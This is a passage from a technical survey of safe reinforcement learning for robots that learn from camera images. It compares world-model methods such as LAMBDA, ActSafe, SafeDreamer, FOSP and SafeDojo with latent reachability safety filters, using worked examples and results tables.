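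The Doggo result mainly reflects sample efficiency. The benchmark's model-free agents, which have no world model, normally train for 100 million steps on that task and 10 million on the others. On most tasks they needed far more steps than LAMBDA to reach the same reward. A million steps with the Point robot would take about half an hour of real time, but the computation took about 18 hours.

The exception was PointPush1, where LAMBDA barely learned to push the box. The model-free agents, whose simulated lidar passes through objects, did better. When As and colleagues made the box partly transparent, so that the goal showed through it, LAMBDA solved the task safely, so its earlier difficulty came from the blocked view.

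They also removed or replaced parts of the method. Without the cost constraint, LAMBDA earned about the same reward as with it on PointGoal1, CarGoal1 and PointButton1. The paper's text reports the same for PointGoal2, but a caption in its appendix lists that task as an exception, along with DoggoGoal1. By contrast, the agents of Ray and colleagues lost more than half their reward under a cost limit. Some of that loss must have come from the algorithms, since an agent can evidently be both safe and successful on these tasks.

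LAMBDA was generally less safe and less successful when it averaged over the five models instead of taking the highest estimates, and it no longer solved PointButton1. This test removed optimism and pessimism together, so it does not show how much each contributed.

In the third test, As and colleagues kept the world model but replaced the learned policy with a planner that searched over short action sequences and rejected unsafe ones. The planner did much worse. It had no critic to estimate the value of anything beyond its horizon, and they believe it failed to find goals that were out of view. LAMBDA typically turned on the spot until it could see the goal.

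### Does pessimism waste the budget?

LAMBDA's average cost across the six tasks was 16.3 against a budget of 25, so about a third of the budget went unused. On PointGoal2, nearly two thirds went unused. The agent could in principle have used the rest to earn more reward. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) similarly consider the tightened constraints of later pessimistic methods excessively conservative.

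The margin covers model error. In the example with five estimates, the true cost might be 22 or 31, and the agent cannot tell which before it acts. If it chose policies whose average estimate was exactly 25, it would exceed the budget about half the time when errors were equally likely in either direction. It would exceed the budget more often than that because exploitation makes underestimates more likely than overestimates.

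The margin may also reduce the reward only slightly. At the blind corner with the 90% camera, giving up a third of the budget would lower the reward by about 2%. On PointGoal1, LAMBDA left more than half its budget unused but got as much reward as the version with no constraint. It more likely lost reward on DoggoGoal1, where the unconstrained version did better. Pessimism may not explain all of the unused budget, since a biased safety critic or a multiplier that stays high too long would have the same effect.

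An agent can also adjust the margin as it learns. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty for model uncertainty to the predicted cost and tune its size using the costs that the agent actually incurs. They prove that a policy that meets the constraint with this penalty added also meets the real constraint, and they report fewer violations than earlier methods in tests that included image-based tasks. The agent has to act before it can adjust the penalty, so the adjustment can't prevent violations caused by an initial margin that is too small.

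### Staying safe while learning

LAMBDA's final policies met the budget, but during training its cost rate exceeded the equivalent limit of 0.025 on every task except PointPush1. On PointGoal1, it took about 34,000 unsafe steps in a million.

*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* points out that an agent needs experience of unsafe states to learn an accurate model, but can avoid those states perfectly only if it has complete knowledge of them beforehand. According to *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026), safe exploration is almost impossible without a prior model, because the agent can discover unsafe transitions only by making them. Every method for safe exploration therefore has to start with some knowledge.

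As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, start with a set of policies already known to be safe. Their agent has a predicted mean μ and an uncertainty σ for the next state, and it treats a dynamics function f as plausible if

|f(s, a) − μ(s, a)| ≤ βσ(s, a)

for every state s, action a and component of the state, where β sets the confidence level. A policy counts as safe if its expected cost is within the budget under every plausible f. In a simplified version of the algorithm, the agent then chooses the policy that solves

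maximise E[ Σₜ ‖σ(sₜ, aₜ)‖ ], subject to C(π, f) ≤ d for every plausible f.

The agent first ignores the task's reward and explores where its model is most uncertain, as long as the highest plausible cost stays within the budget. For example, a fast driving style with a predicted cost of 20 plus or minus 10 is not allowed under a budget of 25. If the agent learns enough about the car from driving slowly to narrow the range to 20 plus or minus 4, the fast style is allowed. After a fixed number of episodes, the agent switches to maximising reward. An agent that pursued reward from the start might never collect the data needed to show that the best policy is safe.

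### What the guarantee covers

ActSafe's theorem guarantees that, with high probability, the policy in every training episode has an expected cost within the budget. After enough episodes, the agent also finds a nearly optimal policy among those it can reach by expanding the safe set in small steps. "Safe" again refers only to expected cost.

The proof requires that the agent sees the true state, knows the reward and cost functions, and starts with at least one safe policy. The environment must also change smoothly with state and action, apart from Gaussian noise, and be regular enough for a Gaussian process to give reliable error bounds. A Gaussian process is a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data.

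The first part of the theorem is much more useful than the second. The number of episodes needed for a nearly optimal policy grows with at least the sixth power of episode length. For the 1,000-step episodes of Safety Gym, the sixth power alone is 10¹⁸.

For images, As and colleagues keep the two-stage plan and the pessimism but replace almost everything on which the proof depends:

| In the theorem | In the image version |
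|---|---|
| True state | Latent state from a recurrent state-space model |
| Gaussian process with proven error bounds | Disagreement within an ensemble of neural networks |
| Highest cost over all plausible models | Predicted cost plus λ times the disagreement, with λ tuned by hand |
| Initial set of safe policies | 200,000 warm-up steps with no penalty for unsafe behaviour |

An optimiser with a logarithmic barrier enforces the constraint. In essence, it adds η log(d − C) to the objective, which falls towards minus infinity as the cost C approaches the budget d. The effective weight on cost is η/(d − C), so with a budget of 25 it is ten times higher at a cost of 24 than at 15. The barrier discourages cost before the policy exceeds the budget, whereas a Lagrange multiplier starts to rise only afterwards. The optimiser's guarantee requires unbiased estimates of cost and gradients, which a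 learned model can't provide.

The ensemble penalty can also miss risks from partial observability. The ensemble measures disagreement about what happens next, given the latent state. If that state no longer represents the vase behind the robot, every member may confidently predict a clear path, and the penalty will be too small.

### ActSafe's experiments

The tests closest to the theory used Gaussian processes and two simple tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. ActSafe incurred no safety cost in ten exploratory episodes. A version that used only the mean prediction was unsafe, and so was OPAX, an exploration method without constraints. ActSafe ended with a lower reward than either.

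The image tests in Safety Gym used five million steps, so the warm-up took 4% of training. With the Point robot and ten seeds, ActSafe violated the constraint far less than LAMBDA, CPO and a version of SafeDreamer on every task, and earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA. It also stayed safe with the four-legged Doggo, although no method managed to push the box with that robot.

Part of this advantage comes from the barrier. When As and colleagues replaced it with LAMBDA's augmented Lagrangian, ActSafe violated the constraint during learning, even with the same warm-up data. Pessimism about the model was not enough by itself to prevent violations.

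Exploration driven by uncertainty helped most when rewards were rare. On three Safety Gym tasks with sparse rewards, ActSafe did much better than an agent that pursued reward alone, and it broke the constraint only once. In a sparse-reward version of the cart task, ActSafe needed one million exploratory steps, compared with 1.25 million for OPAX. The safety constraint had ruled out much of the space that OPAX explored.

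The warm-up is the main problem with using the method on a physical robot, because 200 episodes of unrestrained behaviour could do serious damage. As and colleagues suggest collecting these data under supervision or in a simulator. To test the simulator option, they trained an agent for 300,000 steps and then changed the motor gearing and floor damping. The agent with pessimism stayed safe after the change but sometimes earned less reward, while the agent without pessimism and the barrier did not always stay safe.

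### Falling back on a safe policy

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, criticise ActSafe's first stage because the agent may perform arbitrarily badly at its task while it explores. Their agent, SOOPER, pursues reward and information together and has a cautious policy to fall back on. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and following the cautious policy afterwards. If the total reaches the budget, the cautious policy takes over. For example, ignoring discounting, if the budget is 25 and the cost so far is 10, SOOPER may take an action with an estimate of 12 but not one with an estimate of 16.

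In SOOPER's imagined rollouts, the episode ends whenever the cautious policy would take over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would earn from there. The new policy therefore learns to avoid handing over to the cautious policy whenever it can do better safely. It can be trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, without a multiplier. Under assumptions similar to ActSafe's, Wendl and colleagues prove that the agent stays within its budget in every episode and that its average loss of reward per episode shrinks towards zero.

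SOOPER was tested from images on only one task, swinging up a pole on a cart. It received three consecutive 64 by 64 greyscale images and used an encoder pretrained under different dynamics. It met the constraint throughout and came close to the best possible reward. The task is much easier to observe than Safety Gym, since three consecutive images reveal positions and speeds. On a real race car, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of its cautious policy without breaking the constraint, but it used motion capture instead of a camera.

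### How many models are enough?

Vignola and colleagues return to LAMBDA's idea of sampling models. Their agent must meet a slightly tightened budget in every sampled model, which is the same as requiring the highest sampled cost to meet it. They also prove how many samples make this safe. If each sample has probability p of being close enough to the real environment, at least one of M samples is close with probability 1 − δ when

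M ≥ log δ / log(1 − p).

For p = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, this requires about 3,000 samples. Five would be enough only if each had a 45% chance of being close. Vignola and colleagues call their bound a conservative worst case and found that far fewer samples worked in practice. On a real race car, their agent improved on its starting policy and remained safe, while a version that applied the constraint only to the average estimate incurred higher safety costs. The experiments used state measurements and the proof again requires a Gaussian process, so neither the experiments nor the proof shows how many image-based models an agent needs.

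### Moving the danger into a simulator

*SafeDojo* (2026) trains a robot arm's policy entirely inside a video world model, so the policy does not explore in the real world. The system learns about danger from simulated recordings. For each group of four tasks, the world model and the network that predicts collisions train on 1,500 recordings, half of which contain a collision. To adapt the system to a real arm, the developers add 50 collision-free demonstrations per task.

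On simulated tasks with obstacles near the target, SafeDojo's rate of success without a collision was 8.25 percentage points higher than that of the best alternative. When the obstacles were elsewhere along the arm's path, an arrangement not included in its training, it did only about as well as the best method without a world model. On a real arm, it had the highest average rate of safe success across five tasks.

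SafeDojo uses a Lagrange multiplier to limit predicted collisions, but its objective has no term for epistemic uncertainty. If the video model wrongly predicts that the arm will clear an obstacle, nothing in the objective discourages the policy from exploiting the error.

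## Does planning in a learned model bring violations close to zero?

LAMBDA took about 16 of its 25 permitted unsafe steps per episode, which is still a lot for a robot that works near people or fragile objects. Huang and colleagues tried to bring that number close to zero with SafeDreamer, an agent that learns from images. It got close to zero on five simulated tasks, but results on longer tasks and with robot arms are much more mixed.

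### Why a budget near zero is harder than one of 25

Small errors in predicted cost matter more when the budget is small. A network that outputs probabilities almost never outputs exactly zero. If it predicts a cost of 0.001 for every safe step, it adds 1 to the predicted cost over 1,000 steps, which is 4% of a budget of 25 but half of a budget of 2. With a budget of zero, the agent would have to reject every plan, even one that keeps it still.

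Lowering the cost limit for an existing method does not work well. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* reports a test of PPO with a Lagrange multiplier on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks with lidar observations. With a limit of 2, the cost was between 7.5 and 43.7 on five tasks, and the agent earned almost no reward on the other two. On PointGoal1, lowering the limit from 25 to 2 cut the reward from 14.5 to 8.5 but the cost only from 19.7 to 13.5.

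The multiplier that weights cost against reward can also cause violations, as can the inaccurate critics that Huang and colleagues blame. In one test in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026), agents trained in a world model exceeded a tight cost limit when they learned the multiplier. They stayed within the limit when predicted cost had the same weight as reward, so the cost predictions were apparently good enough.

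A low cost also proves little by itself, because a Safety Gymnasium robot starts each episode in a safe place and can usually stay safe by not moving. The difficulty is keeping the cost near zero while doing the task.

### Searching for a safe plan

SafeDreamer adds a cost head and a safety critic to DreamerV3. Its simplest variant, online safety-reward planning (OSRP), searches for a new plan before every action. The search uses the constrained cross-entropy method:

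1. The agent infers the latent state from the new image and starts with a broad Gaussian distribution for each of the next 15 actions.
2. It draws 500 action sequences and rolls each one out in the world model, which predicts rewards and costs.
3. It classes a sequence as safe if the predicted cost is low enough.
4. If too few sequences are safe, it ranks all 500 by predicted cost, lowest first. Otherwise it keeps only the safe ones and ranks them by predicted reward.
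5. It refits the Gaussians to the highest-ranked sequences and returns to step 2, for six rounds in total.
6. It draws a sequence from the final distribution, executes only the first action, and plans again from the next image.

SafeDreamer predicts 45,000 latent states for each decision. PlaNet's search was similar but ranked action sequences by reward alone. Because of step 4, SafeDreamer first searches for a way out of danger and pursues reward only once it has enough safe sequences.

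The safety test in step 3 scales the predicted cost up to a whole episode. With J for the predicted cost over H steps, L for the episode length and b for the budget, a sequence passes if

(J / H) × L < b.

For example, a predicted cost of 0.3 over 15 steps is 0.02 per step, or 20 over an episode of 1,000 steps:

| Predicted cost over 15 steps | Scaled to 1,000 steps | Budget of 25 | Budget of 2 |
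|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 1 | Passes | Passes |
| 0.3 | 20 | Passes | Fails |
| 1 | 66.7 | Fails | Fails |

With a budget of 2, the predicted cost over 15 steps must stay below 0.03, so a 3% chance of a single unsafe step is enough to rule out a sequence.

This test is stricter than a limit on average cost. It doesn't count past cost, so a robot can't use earlier safe driving to offset a dangerous shortcut. At the blind corner, the test would forbid driving fast after an "obstacle" reading, which the limit on average cost allowed. But it also doesn't count anything beyond the 15 steps. A robot heading for a distant hazard passes the test until the hazard comes within range, and by then the robot may be going too fast to stop.

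### Looking beyond 15 steps

A second variant, OSRP-Lag, addresses this problem with a Lagrange multiplier, λ. It ranks the sequences that pass the test by predicted reward minus λ times predicted cost, which now includes the safety critic's estimate of costs after the plan ends. A PID controller sets λ from the costs of real episodes, up to a maximum of 0.1. Suppose two sequences pass the test, one with a predicted reward of 10 and a long-term cost of 30, the other with a reward of 8 and a cost of 2. OSRP would choose the first, but OSRP-Lag with λ at 0.1 scores them 7 and 7.8 and chooses the second.

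Searching before every action is slow, so a third variant, BSRP-Lag, plans in the background. During training, it uses the augmented Lagrangian to improve a policy on imagined 15-step rollouts. In use, the policy picks each action directly. BSRP-Lag resembles LAMBDA, but uses one world model instead of five sampled ones.

BSRP-Lag also applies its limit in an unusual way. It estimates future cost at each of the 15 steps and compares the limit with the sum of these estimates instead of their average. If the estimates are about equal, a limit of 2 on the sum is as strict as a limit of about 0.13 on each one. Huang and colleagues found that summing brought the real cost closer to zero.

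### SafeDreamer's results from images

Huang and colleagues tested the agents on PointGoal1, PointGoal2, PointPush1, PointButton1 and CarGoal1, with five runs per task and two million training steps. They set a cost limit of 2 for every constrained method, including LAMBDA and Safe SLAC, whose developers had used 25. They avoided a limit of zero because even completely safe states had a slightly positive predicted cost, so online planning would have found no acceptable sequence of actions. BSRP-Lag worked with a limit of zero on some tasks but needed more data.

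BSRP-Lag earned about the same reward as LAMBDA with 94.3% lower safety cost. On PointGoal1 and PointPush1, SafeDreamer also matched the reward of DreamerV3, which had no cost limit.

However, the robots in these experiments had a rear camera as well as a front one. Huang and colleagues added it to give the planning agents more information, and all agents in the comparison had the same setup. A vase behind the robot is therefore usually in view, so the agent has much less to remember than in the original Safety Gym tasks. The results show that planning can keep cost very low when most of the hazards are in view, but they are weaker evidence about hazards that have gone out of view.

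No variant was best on every task. On PointButton1, where gremlins move around, OSRP earned more reward than BSRP-Lag, perhaps because it predicts their movements again before each action. On PointPush1, the best strategy is to wedge the robot's head into a gap in the box and push. BSRP-Lag learned this, but the online planners rarely found it because it is hard to discover among a few hundred short random action sequences. On PointGoal2, which has more obstacles, OSRP-Lag was more cautious than OSRP because its safety critic also accounted for long-term costs.

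Short plans would still be a problem even with a perfect model. Huang and colleagues also tested a planner that used the simulator itself to predict outcomes, and it still had trouble staying safe on PointButton1. They attribute this to the lack of a safety critic to estimate costs beyond the planner's 15 steps. The planner also tried only 150 action sequences per round, because simulation is slow.

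Two results suggest that the cost predictions depend on how much of the scene the latent state holds. Without the reconstruction loss, reward on PointGoal1 rose more slowly and cost did not fall at all. On PointGoal2, cost fell further when the random part of the latent state was larger. The first result does not show that a decoder is necessary, though, because Huang and colleagues removed the reconstruction loss without replacing it with another training signal.

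Two driving tasks, also with 64 by 64 images, give an idea of how much reward is lost by making the agent safer. In a racing game where skidding incurs a cost, BSRP-Lag reduced the average cost from DreamerV3's 580 to 0.04 and lost less than 2% of the reward. On a track with barriers, it reduced the cost from 56 to 0.43 but lost about 21% of the reward.

### Starting from recorded data

SafeDreamer has to cause violations to learn about them. *FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2024) moves most of that learning to recorded data. The FOSP agent first trains a world model and a policy on 600 recorded episodes, a third each from a safe policy, an unsafe policy and random actions. For each state, it estimates the probability that the policy will avoid violations from then on. Training emphasises reward where this probability is high and reducing cost where it is low.

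The agent then continues to learn in the environment, freezing the old policy and training a new one. Both policies propose an action at every step, and the agent picks one at random, with a higher probability for the one with the better balance of estimated reward and cost. The agent can therefore rely on the old policy while the new one is still poor.

Cao and colleagues used five image-based tasks, four of them the same as SafeDreamer's. The table shows averages after half a million steps in the environment:

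| Agent | Recorded data first? | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOSP | Yes | 16.6 | 0.54 |
| SafeDreamer, no online planning | Yes | 12.5 | 1.01 |
| SafeDreamer, online planning | No | 12.9 | 1.77 |
| DreamerV3, no cost limit | Yes | 20.8 | 171.1 |

FOSP had the lowest safety cost and earned about a fifth less reward than DreamerV3. The policy often broke the constraint when trained on mostly safe recordings, and was too cautious to explore when trained on mostly unsafe ones. Cao and colleagues think the world model predicts costs poorly when it has seen too little of either kind. The method therefore still depends on having a good deal of recorded unsafe behaviour.

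### When the safe plan is to do nothing

In their survey, Wang and colleagues warn that an agent can look safer just because it stops often. Two later studies of SafeDreamer on other tasks found something similar. Both used sensor readings instead of images, so they tested SafeDreamer's planning but not its perception.

*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* describes SPOWL, an agent that uses lidar and readings from the robot's own body. SPOWL's developers found that no fixed cost threshold for safe plans worked well. If the planner counts only the predicted cost within its three-step plans, a threshold of 1 still allows about 70 unsafe steps in a 200-step episode. Much lower thresholds reduced reward. If the planner also counts the critic's estimate of long-term cost, almost every plan exceeds the threshold at the start of training, when the policy is still dangerous,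 and the agent barely explores.

SPOWL therefore compares each plan with its current policy. It rolls out the policy several times in the world model, averages the predicted reward and cost, and searches for action sequences that do at least as well on both. Before acting, it uses its critics to compare the plan's first action with the policy's choice, and follows the policy if the planned action looks worse on either reward or cost. The standard for plans rises as the policy improves. In the experiments, more than 60% of actions came from plans.

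The results after five million steps, with SafeDreamer retrained on the same sensor readings, are:

| Task | SPOWL, reward | SPOWL, cost | SafeDreamer, reward | SafeDreamer, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 26.9 | 1.5 | 12.0 | 10.3 |
| PointGoal2 | 13.7 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 0 |
| PointPush1 | 18.7 | 1.8 | 12.5 | 7.3 |
| PointButton1 | 10.0 | 5.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| CarGoal1 | 31.3 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 0 |
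| DoggoGoal1 | 19.0 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0 |

SPOWL and SafeDreamer had similar average costs, about 2.5 and 3.0, but SPOWL earned far more reward on every task. On PointButton1 and DoggoGoal1, SafeDreamer was safe but earned almost no reward.

SPOWL did well on PointPush1, where SafeDreamer's online planners had struggled. This may be because SPOWL's search always includes sequences from its trained policy. SafeDreamer's search can include them too, but Huang and colleagues left them out for image tasks. SPOWL also has no decoder, and adding one lowered its reward without making it safer. This need not contradict SafeDreamer's reconstruction test, because lidar readings are already compact and contain no walls or floor textures to filter out.

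The low costs apply only to the finished policy. On these six tasks, SPOWL took between about 50,000 and 140,000 unsafe steps in five million training steps. Its developers acknowledge the early violations and leave learning from pixels to future work.

### Planning through subgoals

Long tasks pose a further problem, because the way to the goal may lead away from it at first. Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026), in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, divide the work between two policies. The high-level policy sets a subgoal a short distance away, and the low-level policy has a fixed number of steps to reach it. The agent, ITES, checks safety at both levels:

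- A cost model estimates the probability that each proposed subgoal is safe, and a safety critic with a Lagrange multiplier accounts for long-term cost. Without the critic, the high-level policy could choose a safe spot behind an obstacle that the robot could not easily reach.
- During training, the world model rolls out the low-level policy for a random number of steps, and the cost model checks the state it arrives in. Checking every state on the way made training less stable.

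ITES also uses sensor readings. Gorbov and colleagues tested it with a four-legged robot in two mazes, where coming too close to a wall incurs a cost, and with an arm that has to push an object around a hazardous area:

| Task | Cost limit | ITES, success | ITES, cost | SafeDreamer, success | SafeDreamer, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-shaped maze | 25 | 88% | 15.2 | 0% | 13 |
| W-shaped maze | 200 | 35% | 183 | 0% | 216.3 |
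| Pushing | 25 | 42% | 12.8 | 0% | 6.7 |

In the C-shaped maze, SafeDreamer kept its cost low mainly by standing still. The reward there depends on the straight-line distance to the goal, so walking around a wall temporarily lowers the reward. Of the five agents trained without subgoals, three never reached the goal, and the other two reached it at most 20% of the time.

ITES solves tasks that SafeDreamer could not, but its costs are not close to zero. Gorbov and colleagues write that it met the cost limit of 25 consistently across random seeds, but the cost they report for the C-shaped maze, 15.2 ± 17.3, makes this doubtful. If 17.3 is the standard deviation across the five seeds, at least one seed must have exceeded the limit, because five values between 0 and 25 with a mean of 15.2 cannot have a standard deviation above 14.

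ITES trained in 24 hours on the mazes, while SafeDreamer needed 72, because ITES has a simpler world model. Using ITES with images would require a way to turn an image into a position that can serve as a subgoal. At present, the designer has to specify this mapping by hand for each task.

### Training robot arms in a video model

*SafeDojo* extends the idea to vision-language-action models, large networks that turn a camera image and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. The images are 256 by 256 pixels, and the world model is a video generator with 14 billion parameters.

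In each round of training, the policy attempts the same task 16 times inside the video model, eight actions at a time. One network scores the predicted frames for success, and a much smaller network estimates the probability of hitting an obstacle at each step. Training then makes an attempt's actions more likely if its reward was above the average of the 16, and less likely if its collision cost was above average. A Lagrange multiplier sets the weight of the cost relative to the reward.

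*SafeDojo* defines the cost of an attempt as the average of its 16 highest collision probabilities, with a limit of 0.2. Averaging over every step would make a short dangerous moment in a long attempt look safe. If the collision probability is 0.9 for 16 of 240 steps and zero otherwise, the average over all steps is 0.06, while *SafeDojo*'s cost is 0.9.

The limit applies to predictions, and meeting it did not prevent real collisions. In one analysis, the predicted cost of the selected policy was 0.101, about half the limit, and *SafeDojo* notes that this does not establish that the policy meets its constraint in use. In the simulator, the arm still hit an obstacle in about 27% of episodes when obstacles were near the target. Averaging the results over the 16 tasks gives this comparison:

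| Method | Task success | Success without a collision | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 52.1% | 39.0% | 36.1% |
| AEGIS, which corrects unsafe actions | 32.4% | 28.5% | 18.5% |
| SafeVLA, constrained training without a world model | 54.3% | 45.0% | 28.8% |
| *SafeDojo* | 64.5% | 53.3% | 27.3% |

*SafeDojo*'s collision rate was almost the same as SafeVLA's, so most of its lead in collision-free success came from completing more tasks. With obstacles elsewhere along the arm's path, it collided in 26% of episodes, compared with 24% for SafeVLA.

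On real arms, *SafeDojo* completed 70% of trials without a collision and SafeVLA 36%. The difference is large, but it is based on ten trials for each of five tasks. FOSP was also far from zero violations on a real arm. With obstacles and targets that were not in its recorded data, it broke the constraint in 50% to 60% of tests before fine-tuning and 20% to 30% after.

### Leaving room for prediction errors

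*JEPA-Shield* (2026) notes that SafeDreamer and *SafeDojo* leave no explicit margin for prediction errors, which can make an unsafe manoeuvre look acceptable near the safety limit. One remedy is to measure the world model's typical error and stay that far from the limit.

Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) do this in *Pixels to Proofs* with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to bound future ones. They set aside some recorded transitions, compare the model's predictions with them, and choose a bound that covers nearly all the errors. The planner then surrounds its predicted path with a tube containing every path that errors within the bound could produce, and accepts the plan only if the whole tube is safe.

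To keep the probability of failure over T steps to at most δ, the method allows the bound at each step to fail with probability δ/T. A 5% risk over 15 steps allows 0.33% per step, which requires at least 299 recorded transitions. With fewer, the method can't give a finite bound.

They tested the planner, called SLS², in simulation with images as input. One task was to move a cube without lifting it above a set height, and another was to move a rope around an obstacle with two arms:

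| Planner | Cube, safe runs | Rope, safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| SLS² | 94% | 100% |
| Same planner without error margins | 25–31% | 69–78% |
| Same planner without any safety constraint | 0% | 54% |

Most of the improvement on the cube task came from the margins, which reduced success only slightly. SLS² completed 97% of the cube runs and 89% of the rope runs. But with about 35 runs per task, even a perfect record is compatible with a true failure rate of several per cent.

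Nath and colleagues prove that the latent state stays inside the tube with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof assumes that errors in use follow the same pattern as the recorded ones, which may not hold once the planner steers the robot into situations the recordings rarely include. They reduce this risk by keeping plans within the region the recordings cover. A separate network classifies each latent state as safe or unsafe from the embedding of a single image, so it cannot account for an obstacle that has left the camera's view.

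## Can a safety filter check each action from camera images?

Planners such as SafeDreamer search for actions that are both useful and safe, while a safety filter handles only safety. A separate controller, the task policy, proposes an action, and the filter either lets it through or replaces it. The task policy can be a neural network or a person with a remote control, so one filter can serve many tasks. Filters that work from camera images have prevented many spills and collapses in tests with robot arms, but none can guarantee safety.

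### A rule for every step

A limit on average cost lets harmless episodes offset a very bad one. A step-wise (or state-wise) constraint prevents this by forbidding the robot to enter an unsafe state at any step. In *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning with Pixel Observations*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that limits on average cost are too soft to enforce such a rule. They aim to bring violations as close to zero as possible, both during and after training.

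To enforce the rule, the filter has to step in while some action can still prevent a failure. Checking only whether the next state is a failure isn't enough, because a robot skidding towards a staircase may be unable to brake in time even though it hasn't fallen yet.

### The point of no return

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, computes when a robot can no longer avoid failure. It starts from a margin function ℓ(s), which is negative in failure states and positive elsewhere. The states with a negative margin form the failure set. The unsafe set also includes every state from which the robot will eventually fail whatever it does.

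To find the unsafe set, define the value V(s) as the lowest margin the robot will ever reach from state s if it acts as safely as possible. This value satisfies the safety Bellman equation,

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a)) },

where f(s, a) is the state that follows action a. The value is the smaller of the present margin and the best value available at the next step. An ordinary critic adds up future rewards, so later gains can offset a loss. Here the minimum keeps the worst moment, and nothing that happens later can raise it. A negative value means that failure is unavoidable.

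Take a robot near a staircase that can be in one of four states:

| State | Margin ℓ | Next state if it brakes | Next state if it drives on | Value V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked | 3 | Parked | Rolling | 3 |
| Rolling | 2 | Parked | Skidding | 2 |
| Skidding | 1 | Fallen | Fallen | −1 |
| Fallen | −1 | Fallen | Fallen | −1 |

The last column is calculated by setting V equal to ℓ everywhere and applying the equation repeatedly. In the first round, only the skidding state changes, to min(1, −1) = −1. In the second round, the rolling state keeps its value of min(2, max(3, −1)) = 2, because braking still works there. No values change after that.

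The filter can now check each proposed action by the value of the state it leads to. If the robot is parked and the proposed action is to start rolling, the filter allows it. If the robot is already rolling and the proposed action is to drive on, the next state has a value of −1, so the filter brakes instead. A filter that checked only the margin would have allowed the robot to drive on, since a skidding robot still has a margin of 1.

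The equation has an awkward feature, which is that it can have several solutions. In this example, a value of −1 in all four states also satisfies it, although that would make even the parked robot unsafe. Learning algorithms therefore use a discounted version,

V(s) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a)) },

which has a single solution for any γ below 1. But discounting makes the filter short-sighted. Suppose the skid lasts longer, with a margin of 1 at every step until the fall. The value n steps before the fall is then 1 − 2γⁿ. At γ = 0.9, this is positive from seven steps away, so the filter would treat a doomed robot as safe. At γ = 0.9999, that happens only from nearly 7,000 steps away.

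### Reachability inside a world model

Traditional solvers store the value on a grid of states, which is feasible for only a few dimensions. They also need a formula for the margin, and nobody can write one for a bag of sweets that is about to spill. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, replace the state with the latent state of a world model and learn everything else from data:

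1. They train a world model on recorded images and actions, including some failures.
2. They train a failure classifier, ℓ(z), on images labelled safe or failed. Its loss pushes the output above a small positive number for safe images and below the corresponding negative number for failures.
3. They freeze the world model and use reinforcement learning to solve the discounted equation on imagined rollouts. This produces a value network and a fallback policy, which picks the actions with the highest value.
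4. In use, the world model predicts the latent state that would follow the proposed action. If its value is above a threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over for that step.

Each rollout starts from the encoding of a recorded image, because an arbitrary latent vector might not correspond to any real situation. The recordings for step 1 must contain failures, but the robot does not need to fail again in step 3.

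In theory the threshold could be zero. Nakamura and colleagues set it at 0.4 in one experiment and 0.3 in another, to allow for numerical errors and delays.

When the world model's predictions are random, their equation uses the average next value, which weakens the step-wise rule considerably. Suppose the value is 1 if an action turns out safe and −1 if it leads to failure. If the probability of failure is p, the average is 1 − 2p, so a threshold of zero permits any risk below 50%, and a threshold of 0.4 permits any risk below 30%. At the blind corner, both thresholds would stop the robot from driving fast after an "obstacle" reading, when the risk is 69%, but would allow it at a risk of 25%. Nakamura and colleagues mention that a designer could instead use the worst of several sampled predictions.

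### Blocks and sweets

The first test used a simulated car that has to steer around an obstacle, where a grid method can calculate the true unsafe set. The filter received an image and the car's heading. It wrongly classed 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. The fallback policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting points where a perfect controller could avoid it, compared with 246 for a policy trained on the true state.

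The second task was to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. The robot arm was allowed to touch and tilt the outer blocks, so a rule against contact would have been too strict. In one recorded failure, the classifier detected the fallen blocks at step 28, but the value had already turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip. The results for 50 runs were:

| Method | Lifted safely | Block fell | Not finished |
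|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Filter based on estimated risk, limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Filter based on estimated risk, limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent reachability filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The two filters in the middle rows used the same world model and classifier, but estimated the discounted probability of failure and overrode any action for which it exceeded a fixed limit. With the stricter limit, a block fell in 11 of 50 runs, compared with 10 for the reachability filter, which had the advantage that the robot could still do its task.

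The third test used a real arm and an open bag of Skittles. The training data consisted of 1,000 sequences of random movements, 150 safe lifts and 150 spills, with failures labelled by hand. A policy that had learned to lift the bag by its closed end spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs, often most of the bag. With the filter it spilled in four, and in three of those it lost only one Skittle. A well-trained policy lost one Skittle in 15 runs with or without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it.

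The same filter worked for bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth. It failed to prevent spills from bags of classic and peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder recognised the similarity between the bags, but that the dynamics model had not learned how a stiff bag moves.

### Treating the unfamiliar as unsafe

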